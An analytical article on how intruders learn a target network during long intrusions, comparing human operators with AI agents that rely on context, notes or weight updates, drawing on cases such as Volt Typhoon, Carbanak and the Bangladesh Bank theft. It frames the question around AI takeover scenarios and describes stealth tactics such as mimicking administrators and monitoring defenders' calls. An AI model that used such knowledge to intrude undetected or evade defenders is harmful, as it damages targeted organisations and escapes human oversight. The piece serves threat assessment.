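# Learning a target network during a long intrusion: human operators and AI agents

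## Background on long intrusions and AI agents

A network intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computers and accounts. Many intrusions end within days, but in some the intruders stay for months or years and learn how the organisation names its machines, what its administrators normally do, and which parts of the network nobody watches. *Target familiarity* is knowledge about one particular organisation and its network that makes later actions there faster, surer or less conspicuous, but is of little use elsewhere. An operator is a person who directs an intrusion by hand after the first break-in, and can build up this knowledge while doing so. Attackers have recently begun to use AI agents as well, which store what they learn in different places from a person.

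### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide intrusions into stages in several ways. According to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network*, Rob Joyce, who then ran the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, listed six stages in a 2016 public talk: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence (making sure the access lasts), installing tools, moving laterally from one machine to others, and collecting and using the data. Four broader stages are enough for following what an intruder has to learn: first access, exploring, widening access, and reaching the goal.

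First access can take little knowledge of the victim. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly review from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, traces 32% of the break-ins with a known entry point to flaws in software. A product has the same flaw at every customer, and a stolen password works even for a thief who knows nothing about the company. Some criminal groups split the job, so that one group breaks in and another takes over. Kutscher (2026), in the announcement of the review, puts the median time to that hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, which is too short to learn a network, against more than eight hours in 2022.

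An intruder starts learning the network after getting in. At that point they usually control one machine or account, often an unimportant one, and have to find out what other machines exist, what each is for, who has administrator rights and where the valuable data is. They use those answers to reach more accounts and machines, which gives them more to explore, so in practice exploring and widening access alternate for as long as the intrusion lasts. Reaching the goal may then be quick, if the goal is to encrypt everything and demand money, or may go on for months, if it is to keep reading somebody's mail.

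Most of the learning happens in the middle of the intrusion because the information is available only inside the network. Product manuals don't describe how a particular company has connected its products over fifteen years, or which of its four thousand accounts belongs to the engineer who can switch off the backups. Intruders also need local knowledge to stay unnoticed. Mandiant's investigators describe long-staying groups that imitate software already present in the victim's network and use valid accounts, so that their activity resembles that of the victim's own administrators. To do this, the intruders have to know what those administrators normally do. Joyce claimed that the agency knows its targets' networks "better than the people who designed and run them."

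The boundaries are not sharp. Joyce's teams learned a good deal before they had any access, including who the key people were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network extended. Some of the middle also goes quickly. In the cases behind *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos found a median of 3.4 hours between the break-in and the first attempt on Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users and machines. Active Directory works in much the same way everywhere, so intruders can apply general skill gained on earlier victims without being familiar with the new target.

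### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion. Across the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before but far below earlier medians of 416 days in 2011, 99 in 2016 and 24 in 2020. The spread of the 2025 cases suggests that long intrusions are more common than the median alone would imply.

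| Time before discovery, 2025 | All cases | Ransomware | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

Six percent of the cases ran for more than a year. Because the median is only the midpoint, it would still be 14 days if all of those cases had run for ten years.

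Dwell times vary this much because intruders have different aims. A ransomware group has to announce itself to get paid, and its ransom note ends the dwell time. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker, after a median of five days. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, and the median for espionage was 122 days. In one set of espionage cases, in which the intruders used a back door called BRICKSTORM, the average was 393 days. North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, also had a median of 122 days, but they are an unusual case because they learn about the company as any new employee does and can ask colleagues.

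The median also depends on whose cases are counted. Sophos reports a median of three days across 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. But 84% of those cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than two-thirds came from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. The median was two days for monitored customers and five for those who called for help after the fact. The gap between three days and 14 is therefore probably due more to differences in clientele than to any disagreement about attackers. For a patient intrusion into a carefully chosen organisation, 122 days is a better guide than either figure.

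Even that may be too low, because the statistics leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, and investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest evidence that survives. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, while BRICKSTORM cases averaged 393 days, so Mandiant warns that the record of how the intruders first got in has likely gone by the time anyone looks. But dwell time is only an upper limit on the time an intruder spends learning the network, because an intruder can leave a back door untouched for months.

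### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model takes in text and produces text, which can include requests to run a command or open a file, for example. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and adds the result to the text. The model uses all of this text to produce its next step. The harness also manages the model's text and keeps its files. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents one such loop, for agents built on the company's Claude models.

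What the model does with the text depends on its weights, which are numbers, commonly many billions of them, set during training. The weights do not change after training, so the agent uses the same ones at its thousandth step inside a network as at its first. Every other copy of the model also uses these weights, whatever its task.

Anything new therefore has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, units of about four characters of English, so a window of a million tokens holds around four million characters. A model can learn a great deal from this text. If it is shown a company's abbreviations, for example, it will start using them correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

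The context window starts out empty, apart from whatever instructions the harness puts there. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An agent also can't fit a 122-day intrusion into one long session. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani points out that even a million-token window fills up, that performance declines well before it is full, and that even a 24-hour run won't fit in any window that developers have planned.

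Anthropic's guidance for developers describes three ways a harness can work around the problem. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Clearing deletes old tool results that only take up room. Memory stores information outside the context window. With the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions.

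How well any of this works depends on both the model and the harness. Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added context resets to the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this example to argue that harnesses are full of assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A poor result from last year's agent is therefore weak evidence of how well this year's agent will perform.

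### One fact, three places to keep it

Suppose a security firm, with a company's permission, sets an agent to test the company's network. The agent asks for a list of machines and gets back Danube, Tagus, Oder, Como and Garda. It checks four of them and finds live customer data on Danube and Tagus, and dummy test data on Como and Garda. From this it learns that the company names its real servers after rivers and its test servers after lakes. This is a small piece of target familiarity and is useless on any other network, but here it saves the agent from wasting an afternoon on test servers.

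At first the fact is only in the context window, where the model can use it immediately. If a machine called Vistula turns up an hour later, the model can treat it as a live server even though no one has stated the naming rule. The context also still contains the surrounding detail, including failed guesses. All of this is lost when the session ends. It may be lost sooner if compaction produces a summary that mentions the customer databases but leaves out the names because they did not seem important at the time.

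The agent can instead write a note in a file, such as "servers named after rivers are live, and those named after lakes are for testing." The note outlasts the session, other agents can read it, and it takes seconds to change if the company renames its servers. But someone or something has to notice the pattern, decide it is worth recording, and get the note back into the context window when it matters. The harness can load a short file in full at the start. If there are thousands of entries, it needs a retrieval memory, a store from which it loads only the entries that seem relevant, and a search for "customer records" may not find a note about rivers.

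The third place is the weights. Someone has to train the model further on text that contains the fact or on examples that reflect it. If the training works, the model will treat Vistula as a live server without looking anything up or using space in its context window. This takes a training run, and another if the company changes its naming. It also carries some risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. That is too much trouble for one naming rule, so the argument for using the weights rests on the thousands of small regularities that a person absorbs over months and would never think to write down.

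After a few weeks on a network whose machines are named after rivers, a human operator expects the next name to be a river too, whether or not she has written the pattern down. Researchers call lasting improvement from experience during use *continual learning*. In the broad sense, the term covers an agent that keeps good notes. In the narrow sense, only changes to the model's weights count, and an ordinary agent's weights don't change while it works.

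### Why the question matters for takeover scenarios

Some scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back, depend on long, targeted intrusions. In these scenarios, an AI system gets into a defended organisation, such as a laboratory or a power company, and prepares while staying undetected. Their plausibility depends partly on whether an AI system could learn enough about the organisation to keep working inside it without being noticed.

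The dwell times above cannot settle this, because they come mostly from intrusions run by people. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its 661 cases, and that was a faked video. AI has improved considerably since those cases closed, but in October 2026 Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* still found attackers adopting agents more slowly than the technology would allow. The dwell times do show that human operators often have months inside a target to learn it.

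An AI agent might learn a target network much faster than a human operator, because it reads in minutes what takes a person a week and can write down everything it finds. But if the operator knowledge that matters can't be put into notes, the agent might never become as familiar with the network. The question is whether an agent with fixed weights can match a human operator's familiarity with the target by using its context window, its files and what it retrieves from them, or whether it would need continual learning in the narrow sense, with its weights updated as it works.

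## What human operators learn about a network

The best-known claim about how well intruders can know a network comes from Joyce (2016), in the conference talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*. Joyce was head of the NSA's hacking unit and had earlier been deputy head of the part of the agency that defends networks. According to SecurityWeek's *NSA’s Rob Joyce Explains ‘Sand and Friction’ Security Strategy*, he said that his teams "put the time in" until they knew a network better than its designers and "the people who are securing it."

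Designers know what they meant to build, and administrators know the parts they look after, but an intruder has a reason to find out what is actually on the network. Joyce's examples were mostly about neglect. According to The Register, he described cases in which NSA staff tested a network, reported its weaknesses, and came back two years later to find that the owners hadn't fixed them.

None of this proves the claim. Outsiders cannot check secret operations, and Markman noted in a summary of the talk in *Fast-Forward* that there is no recording of the questions that followed. Better evidence comes from intrusions that investigators have since described publicly.

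### Four kinds of knowledge

What an intruder can learn about an organisation falls into roughly four kinds, which overlap.

Naming and layout cover which machines exist, what the organisation calls them, what each one does and which others it can reach. An intruder who knows this can go straight to the machine that holds the payroll or the plant drawings, without wrong guesses that take time and may leave a trace that somebody notices. Joyce also talked about the places where an office network meets systems that its owners may think of as separate, such as heating and ventilation controllers.

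Administrators' habits and working hours matter because patient intruders tend to work through stolen accounts, and departing from the real owner's routine can give them away. Joyce told his audience that if a seemingly legitimate user starts opening data for the first time, someone has probably taken over the account. An intruder who knows the routine can follow it. Intruders who know an organisation's habits can also tell when it relaxes its rules. Markman recalls Joyce's example of a vendor who asks for special access over a weekend to fix a fault.

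An intruder also benefits from knowing what the organisation monitors. A list of its security products isn't enough to show this, because staff may not read the logs. Joyce said that defenders often missed suspicious activity that their own logs had recorded. At first, knowing what the defenders watch helps an intruder avoid discovery. Later, it can help them find out whether the defenders have noticed them and decide whether to stay.

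Business processes are the steps an organisation follows to do its work, such as who approves a payment, what record it leaves, and how a control-room operator disconnects a power line. An intruder could control every user account on a bank's network and still not know how to send a payment that staff would mistake for one of their own. Thieves and saboteurs often need this knowledge, while an intruder who only wants to read mail can do without most of it.

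### Volt Typhoon: five years of preparation

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies in the United States and its territories. The main public account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. It draws on the American agencies' own work at the victims. The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They concluded that it was getting into position to disrupt plant control systems in a future crisis, rather than doing ordinary spying. The following month, CISA (2024) and its partners repeated the warning in a fact sheet for the people who run such companies.

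Before breaking in, the group studied each target's network structure, security measures, typical user behaviour and key technical staff, partly through web searches and the victims' own sites. Once inside, it collected records of successful logins, which show who works when and on which machine. It also took an interest in individual administrators. It targeted one administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for more data from the same person's browser. The advisory also cites industry investigators who saw operators adjusting commands and repeating them several times, as if experimenting, which looks like people working out an unfamiliar system by hand.

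At one water utility the group spent nine months moving through the network. It reached a file server and the server that manages accounts, and finally a management server next to the plant's control equipment. Saved connections on that last machine may have given it access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In one confirmed compromise the group collected diagrams and documents about control systems and switchgear. The agencies consider this information crucial to understanding, and possibly affecting, the physical plant.

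The group also had to keep what it knew up to date. It probably copied the account database from three of one victim's servers over four years, and it copied another victim's database twice in nine months. The agencies think it did this to check that its stolen accounts still worked. Otherwise, it did very little once it had good access.

The agencies think familiarity with the networks probably helped the group stay hidden. In some cases, for example, the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours so as not to set off alerts. But the advisory also mentions that some victims were small organisations with limited security. A quiet intruder could last for years in a network like that without knowing much about it, because nobody was looking. The five-year figure is therefore weaker evidence that familiarity kept the group hidden than it first appears.

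The public record doesn't show how much of the five years the group spent learning the network. It also can't show whether the group had learned enough to carry out an attack, because the advisory describes preparation for one that had not taken place.

### Carbanak: watching bank staff at work

The Carbanak gang, which began infecting banks in December 2013, is a clearer case of intruders learning about their target after breaking in. The security company Kaspersky helped police in several countries investigate the thefts and described them in Securelist's *The Great Bank Robbery*. An average robbery took two to four months, from infecting the first computer to stealing the money.

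The gang did not necessarily know how a given bank worked, since procedures differ between banks. It learned by recording video of infected computers' screens, together with what the staff typed. Kaspersky describes the videos as fairly poor but good enough to follow what an employee was doing. A bank's manual may list who can approve a transfer, but a recording shows how the business process works in practice. It captures details the clerk may never have described to anyone, such as which screens to open, in what order, and what a routine transfer looks like.

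The gang then stole money in different ways. It made cash machines pay out to waiting accomplices, raised account balances and took the difference, or sent transfers through SWIFT, the network that banks use to exchange payment instructions. An expert quoted by Professional Security said the robbers didn't need to hack the banks' services because they had learned to hide behind legitimate actions. Kaspersky declined to call the campaign technically advanced and emphasized the gang's persistence instead.

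This is the only case here with anything like a success rate. At least half of the financial institutions that the gang got into lost money, typically between $2.5 million and $10 million each. The total of up to $1 billion is an upper limit, since there were at most 100 targets and reaching it would take a loss of about $10 million at every one. Kaspersky doesn't report what happened at the other institutions. Familiarity would look less decisive if the gang had watched the staff there for just as long and still failed, and more decisive if those banks caught it before it had learned their procedures.

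### Bangladesh Bank: fitting the theft to the paperwork

In February 2016 intruders used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to order the transfer of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York, and stole $81 million. *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok* (Shields, 2018), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, attributes the theft to a group working for the North Korean government and reconstructs how the group prepared.

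| Date | What the group did |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Researched banks in Bangladesh online |
| January to February 2015 | Emailed fake job applications to staff with a link to a supposed résumé, and at least three computers tried to download the file |
| March 2015 | Had a back door inside the bank's network |
| May 2015 | Had bank accounts in the Philippines under false names |
| 29 January 2016 | Moved to the system that handles SWIFT payments |
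| February 2016 | Sent the fraudulent payment orders |

The best evidence of what the group learned is in its malware. Bangladesh Bank kept a database of its SWIFT messages and printed them, and the malware interfered with those records so that staff would not notice the fraudulent orders. The group also broke into a bank in Vietnam, where an outside company ran the SWIFT connection and staff read each message as a document on that company's server. There the group designed its concealment around those documents and the program staff used to open them.

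Shields describes this as tailored to the Vietnamese bank's business processes. A tool built to hide payments at one bank would have been of little use at the other, so somebody must have studied how each bank kept its records. This is stronger than most evidence of target familiarity, because investigators had the tools and did not have to infer the attackers' knowledge from the success of the theft.

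The group's knowledge had gaps, too. It made at least four attempts to log in to the payment system, one under the name of a South American currency exchange that had no account there. The group was also attacking that exchange at the time, and Shields thinks the operators probably mixed up their victims. The group had also set one of its tools to be deleted on the morning of 6 February, but bank staff shut the server down on the 5th, the deletion failed, and investigators found the tool.

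Familiarity with the victim was also of limited use because another institution held the money. The intruders had learned to send convincing orders from Dhaka, but checks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blocked thirty of the thirty-five orders, stopping about $850 million in transfers.

According to BBC's *The Lazarus heist*, the group waited about a year apparently because it needed time to arrange escape routes for the money. The accounts in the Philippines fit that explanation, so the wait may not reflect how long the group needed to learn the bank. Some of the useful knowledge also didn't require any time inside the network. According to the bank's lawsuit, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist*, the thieves struck on a Thursday night because the weekend in Bangladesh falls on Friday and Saturday and nobody would be at work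 to notice.

What the group did inside the bank for most of 2015 is unclear. The affidavit's account of what investigators found on the bank's computers jumps from March 2015 to January 2016. Shields wrote the affidavit to justify a criminal complaint and notes that he left out some of what he knew.

### Ukraine 2015: operating three control rooms

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine, striking all three within half an hour. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, examined the case. Their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that the intruders had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months.

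Each of the three companies used a different system to control its part of the grid, and the intruders learned to operate all of them. They also found the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. At one or more companies, they found the backup power supply and reconfigured it so that the company's own buildings would lose power after its customers did. Some of this information was public. Equipment suppliers had posted detailed lists of what the companies used, and anyone could find the makers of the three control systems by searching the web. The rest would have had to come from inside the networks.

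The intruders needed to know the process to carry out this attack. They caused the outage by using the companies' control systems as the companies' own operators would, and opening the breakers at 27 or more substations. The malware found at the companies could not have caused it. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the attackers' strongest capability was the long reconnaissance needed to learn the environment and then act at several sites at once, rather than their tools or expertise.

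That conclusion is mostly an inference from the result. Nobody reported seeing any reconnaissance before the break-ins, and there was too little evidence to tell whether the intruders had copied files out of the networks. SANS and E-ISAC reason that such a well-coordinated attack must have required a great deal of study. They also infer, with high confidence, that the attackers tested some of their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. Both inferences are reasonable, but neither shows how much of the six months the attackers spent learning. They may have understood the control systems by September and then waited until December.

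The damage was also modest for that much preparation. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, even though the intruders had disabled equipment to slow the recovery. SANS and E-ISAC rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

### Scattered Spider: reading the victim's own documents

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that extorts money from large companies, and much of what it learns comes from material its victims wrote. The main government account is FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), which the agencies updated in July 2025 with findings from the previous month. Working from outside, the group first finds out what different employees do and how the company's help desk handles lost passwords. Once it has access, it looks for internal documents about backups, remote access and where the company stores credentials.

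It then searches the company's chat and email to see whether anyone has noticed the intrusion, and often joins the calls where the security team works out its response. The agencies think it does this to learn how the defenders are hunting for it and to prepare new ways in. On the calls, it can hear directly from the defenders what they can see, which most intruders have to guess from indirect signs.

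Carbanak had to work out a procedure by watching people carry it out, whereas Scattered Spider gets much of its information from plain sentences that employees wrote for their colleagues. An AI agent reads fast and could learn a lot from such text in an afternoon.

The advisory describes habits across many intrusions and doesn't follow any single one from start to finish, so it doesn't show how long the learning took or how often a call changed what the group did next. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) reports on a US indictment in which prosecutors allege 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, involving 47 American organisations and at least $115 million in ransoms. That is about three a month, which would leave a single team little time to study each victim.

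But Scattered Spider may not be a single team. *Scattered Spider's Structure More Like a Cybercrime Collective* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Group-IB argues it is a collective of independent clusters. If so, each cluster could spend months on a victim while the collective still carried out three intrusions a month. The habits described in the advisory would also belong to different people, so the members who join incident calls may not be the ones who study help desks.

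A criminal trial might have filled some of these gaps. Two members were due to stand trial in London in June 2026 over an attack on Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. The trial was expected to last six weeks, but they pleaded guilty on the first day, so much of the evidence may never come out in open court. Sawyer (2026), in *Jail for ‘Oliver Twist’ hacker*, puts the cost of the attack at £39 million and reports that all 27,000 employees had to reset their passwords. His report does not say how long the intruders had been inside or what they had learned about the organisation.

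### Succeeding with little knowledge

Intruders can do a lot of harm without knowing their victims. The FBI also blames the group behind the Bangladesh Bank theft for WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. WannaCry copied itself from one Windows computer to another through a flaw they shared, and locked the files on each. The attackers didn't need to know what the victims called their servers or when their administrators went home, and in most cases they probably didn't know who the victims were.

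The same group robbed a central bank of $81 million and, fifteen months later, released WannaCry, which treated every victim alike. The group spent about a year inside the bank because it had to imitate the bank's staff and hide the payments from them to steal the money. WannaCry did not need to blend in, because its ransom demand was meant to be seen, and it did not matter which organisations it hit.

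Scattered Spider has done something similar. According to the FBI and CISA, in many cases the group looks for the victim's account with Snowflake, a service on which companies store large amounts of data, and immediately takes as much as it can. It has to learn that the account exists and how to get into it. After that it needs very little local knowledge, because Snowflake works in much the same way for every customer and the group doesn't have to know which data is valuable if it takes everything.

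An intruder can therefore succeed without knowing the network well, but that knowledge becomes important when the intruder wants something specific, has to stay hidden while getting it, or can only get it by doing what the victim's own staff do. The attacks on the Ukrainian power companies met the third condition, and the bank thefts met all three.

### Which cases get written up

These cases are not a representative sample of intrusions. Government agencies write long advisories about groups that worry them, prosecutors build cases around large losses, and security companies like to publish work that demonstrates their investigators' skill. An intrusion that ended after two days because someone noticed a strange login rarely gets its own report, even though Mandiant's dwell times show that short intrusions are far more common than year-long ones.

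The record also mostly omits failed intrusions, even when the intruders were skilled and patient. Shields's affidavit gives many pages to Bangladesh Bank but only a few lines to other banks that the same group got into, where someone detected the intrusion before any money moved or the bank eventually reversed the transfers. A bank in the Philippines had the group's malware in its network from November 2015 to January 2016 but made no fraudulent transfers. Details of how well the intruders knew that bank would be as informative as anything about the one they robbed, but the affidavit concentrates on connecting the crimes to one another.

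This makes it easy to overestimate how much familiarity with a network helps intruders. Investigators see months of access followed by a successful attack, and the months look like the cause. But the intruders may have spent some of that time opening bank accounts, waiting for a political order, or doing nothing. Determining how much familiarity helped would require comparing intruders who knew their target well with equally skilled intruders who did not, and no public case allows that comparison. The closest evidence is the malware fitted to each bank's records and the operation of three different control systems, because it is hard to see how intruders could have done either without knowing the target.

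The bias matters less for takeover scenarios than for an ordinary company assessing its risks, because most of these published cases, like those scenarios, involve intruders who chose a particular organisation and wanted to stay inside it. But the cases cannot show how often such attempts fail.

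## How familiarity differs from skill, access and time

Knowledge counts as target familiarity only if it makes later actions in one organisation's network faster, more reliable or less conspicuous, and is of little use elsewhere. This excludes a general understanding of Active Directory, which is useful in many networks, and local facts that don't help with any of those actions, such as the canteen menu.

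Familiarity is easy to confuse with skill, access and time because a long intrusion usually involves all four. Skill is what an operator can do on any network. Access is the set of accounts and connections an intruder can use at a given moment. If the company resets every password overnight, the intruder may lose all access but still know which server holds the payroll. Time is how long the intruder has been inside, whether or not they learn anything.

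Product security evaluators already score these factors separately. The standard method is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), and GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, lists its scales. An attack scores up to 19 points for the time it takes, 11 for the knowledge of the product it requires, 10 for the difficulty of getting the necessary access, and 8 for expertise. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) uses similar factors and adds up the points. But secret knowledge of a chip's design works on every copy of the chip, so the knowledge these scales measure applies more widely than familiarity with one network. Adding the points also treats time and knowledge as separate requirements, even though an intruder may spend the time acquiring the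 knowledge.

### Changing the operator or the network

Suppose an operator has worked inside a shipping company's network for four months, and then an equally skilled colleague takes over with the same passwords and tools but no briefing. The first operator could have found a certain contract in twenty minutes by accessing two machines. The colleague takes five hours, accesses thirty machines and sets off an alert. Both have the same skill and access, so the difference is due to familiarity.

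The comparison has to be made early, because the newcomer starts learning at once and the gap narrows. It also misses some of the benefit of familiarity, because the veteran may have obtained several of those passwords only by working out whose accounts to go after, while the newcomer is given them.

Now suppose the veteran moves to a different network instead, again with good access. Whatever carries over is skill, and how much does depends on where she goes. If she moved to a second bank after months inside the first, she would already know what a SWIFT message is and roughly how banks check payments, but not how the new bank stores its records. At a hospital, her knowledge of banking would be no use either.

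This middle layer, knowledge tied to an industry or occupation, is common among ordinary employees. *Human Capital Investment and Work Incentives*, a paper on why firms train their workers, notes that it is more common than knowledge tied to a single firm. Under the definition here, general knowledge of banking counts as skill because it applies to thousands of banks. A language model gets much of this knowledge from training, before it has seen any particular target.

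What carries over can also do harm, as when the Bangladesh Bank thieves apparently mixed up two of their victims.

### General and firm-specific human capital

Since the 1960s, economists have made a similar distinction within human capital, the knowledge and abilities that make a worker productive. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, separated general training, which is useful in many firms, from specific training, which raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Completely specific training is worth nothing to other employers. Much on-the-job training is a mixture of the two, but Becker counted what new employees learn about their organisation as specific. He quoted the economist Alfred Marshall's earlier example of a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, although he probably couldn't earn half that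 salary elsewhere.

Becker wanted to know who would pay for training. Workers keep the benefit of general training when they change jobs, so they are willing to pay for it by accepting lower wages at first. Specific training loses its value when the worker leaves, so how much the worker and the employer are willing to pay for it depends on how likely the worker is to leave.

The same reasoning applies to intruders, because discovery can end their access just as dismissal ends an employee's job. An intruder who expects to last a week would do better to improve skills that will work on the next victim than to study one company. A spy who expects to stay for a year has more reason to learn the local details. This fits the short stays of ransomware groups and the long stays of spies, although ransomware groups have other reasons to hurry.

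The comparison holds except that a second intruder interested in the same company could use everything the first one learned, if the first could pass it on. The head clerk's knowledge is worthless to rival firms because they run different businesses.

### Heart surgeons at several hospitals

It is hard to measure what people lose by changing workplaces, because they usually hold one job at a time and gain general experience as they move. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) avoids this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals during the same months. The data cover more than 38,000 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals.

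Huckman and Pisano compared whether each patient died in hospital, allowing for how ill the patient had been beforehand, with how many bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter at the same hospital and at others. About 18 more operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, which averaged 1.8% in their model. About ten more at other hospitals (also one standard deviation) went with a fall of only 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If experience had produced only general skill, an operation at another hospital should have helped as much as one at the same hospital.

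Influence could also explain why surgeons do better at hospitals where they operate often, since a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best nurses and anaesthetists. To allow for this, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence. The benefit of local experience shrank to 0.26 points but remained statistically significant. The contrast between local and outside experience became much less certain, as chance alone would now produce a difference that large about 13% of the time, up from 3%. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano called their evidence for the familiarity explanation preliminary.

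The effect was also fairly small. Moving all of a typical surgeon's patients to the hospital where the surgeon already did most operations would cut the death rate by an estimated 3% to 11%, depending on how evenly the surgeon had divided the work. Most of these surgeons' ability therefore seems to have carried over from one hospital to another.

For intrusions, the study is good evidence that highly skilled people can do worse in a less familiar place even when they have full access to it. The size of the effect in surgeons is a poor guide to its size in intruders. A bypass operation is much the same everywhere, while networks differ a great deal, so an intruder's performance might drop more after moving to a new network. It might also drop less, because part of a surgeon's advantage may come from nurses who are used to working with that surgeon, and an intruder has no such team.

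### Software maintainers and outside contractors

A much larger gap appears in software work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small comparison using real issues (fault reports or change requests) from one of its own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers to resolve the same issues.

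That range comes from four pairs of times. The maintainers also gave each solution a score of 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, and 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it.

| Work to be done | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that couldn't find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
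| Change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Resolve half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min, on a slightly different version | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

In total, the contractors spent 356 minutes on tasks that took the maintainers 35 minutes, about ten times as long. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's solution still needed work. METR has no contractor times for two other tasks, including the only long one, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

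In a comment on METR's results, Samuel Albanie took a factor of ten as a rough value for the speedup from deep familiarity with a codebase. The real value is probably lower, because the contractors also lacked some general skill, and some had to find out what a standard tool or statistical method was. Albanie points out that METR's employees may also be unusually good at this kind of work. Newcomers also have to read the instructions, which adds a lot to the total time when the job itself takes five minutes. In a sample of METR's other short tasks, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. The ratio might therefore be smaller for a job that takes a week.

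Software maintenance is more like an intrusion than surgery is, because maintainers and intruders both have to find their way around a complicated system that other people built. The contractors were slow even though they had the code, so having access to information is different from knowing where to look in it. An intruder would often start with less, because no one provides them with a description of the problem and the relevant files.

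METR measured one part of the definition of familiarity, how much faster familiar people worked, and Huckman and Pisano measured another, how much more reliably they worked. Neither study measured whether familiarity makes people less conspicuous, which may be its most important benefit in a long intrusion.

METR also gave the issues to three AI models from 2024. Unlike the contractors, the models knew the tools, but they had trouble with the wider context of the codebase, and none of them added the comments to the ten files in 30 attempts. Those models are too old for their failures to reveal much about current agents. The human times are still relevant because METR rates the difficulty of its test tasks by how long they take skilled people who are new to them. AI Engineer (2025), a conference organiser, compares these people to an engineer in the first day or week of a job, and the same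 applies to METR's cybersecurity tasks. METR (2026) lists needing no prior knowledge as one way its tasks differ from real work. An agent that completes an eight-hour hacking task has therefore matched a skilled newcomer, while an operator who already knew the network might have needed only an hour or two.

### What complete notes leave out

If the newcomer at the shipping company also had the veteran's complete notes and time to read them, they would avoid many of the wrong turns. If they were still slower or more conspicuous than the veteran, the remaining difference would come from tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but couldn't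 describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same.

A lack of tacit knowledge can delay even experts who have a written account of what to do. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists who were trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings once set vibrating. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported extremely long ringing times that nobody in the West could reproduce. Much of the difficulty was in hanging the crystal from a thread without the thread absorbing its energy. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still couldn't reproduce the result. They succeeded in June 1999, after the Russian had worked with them for another week. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

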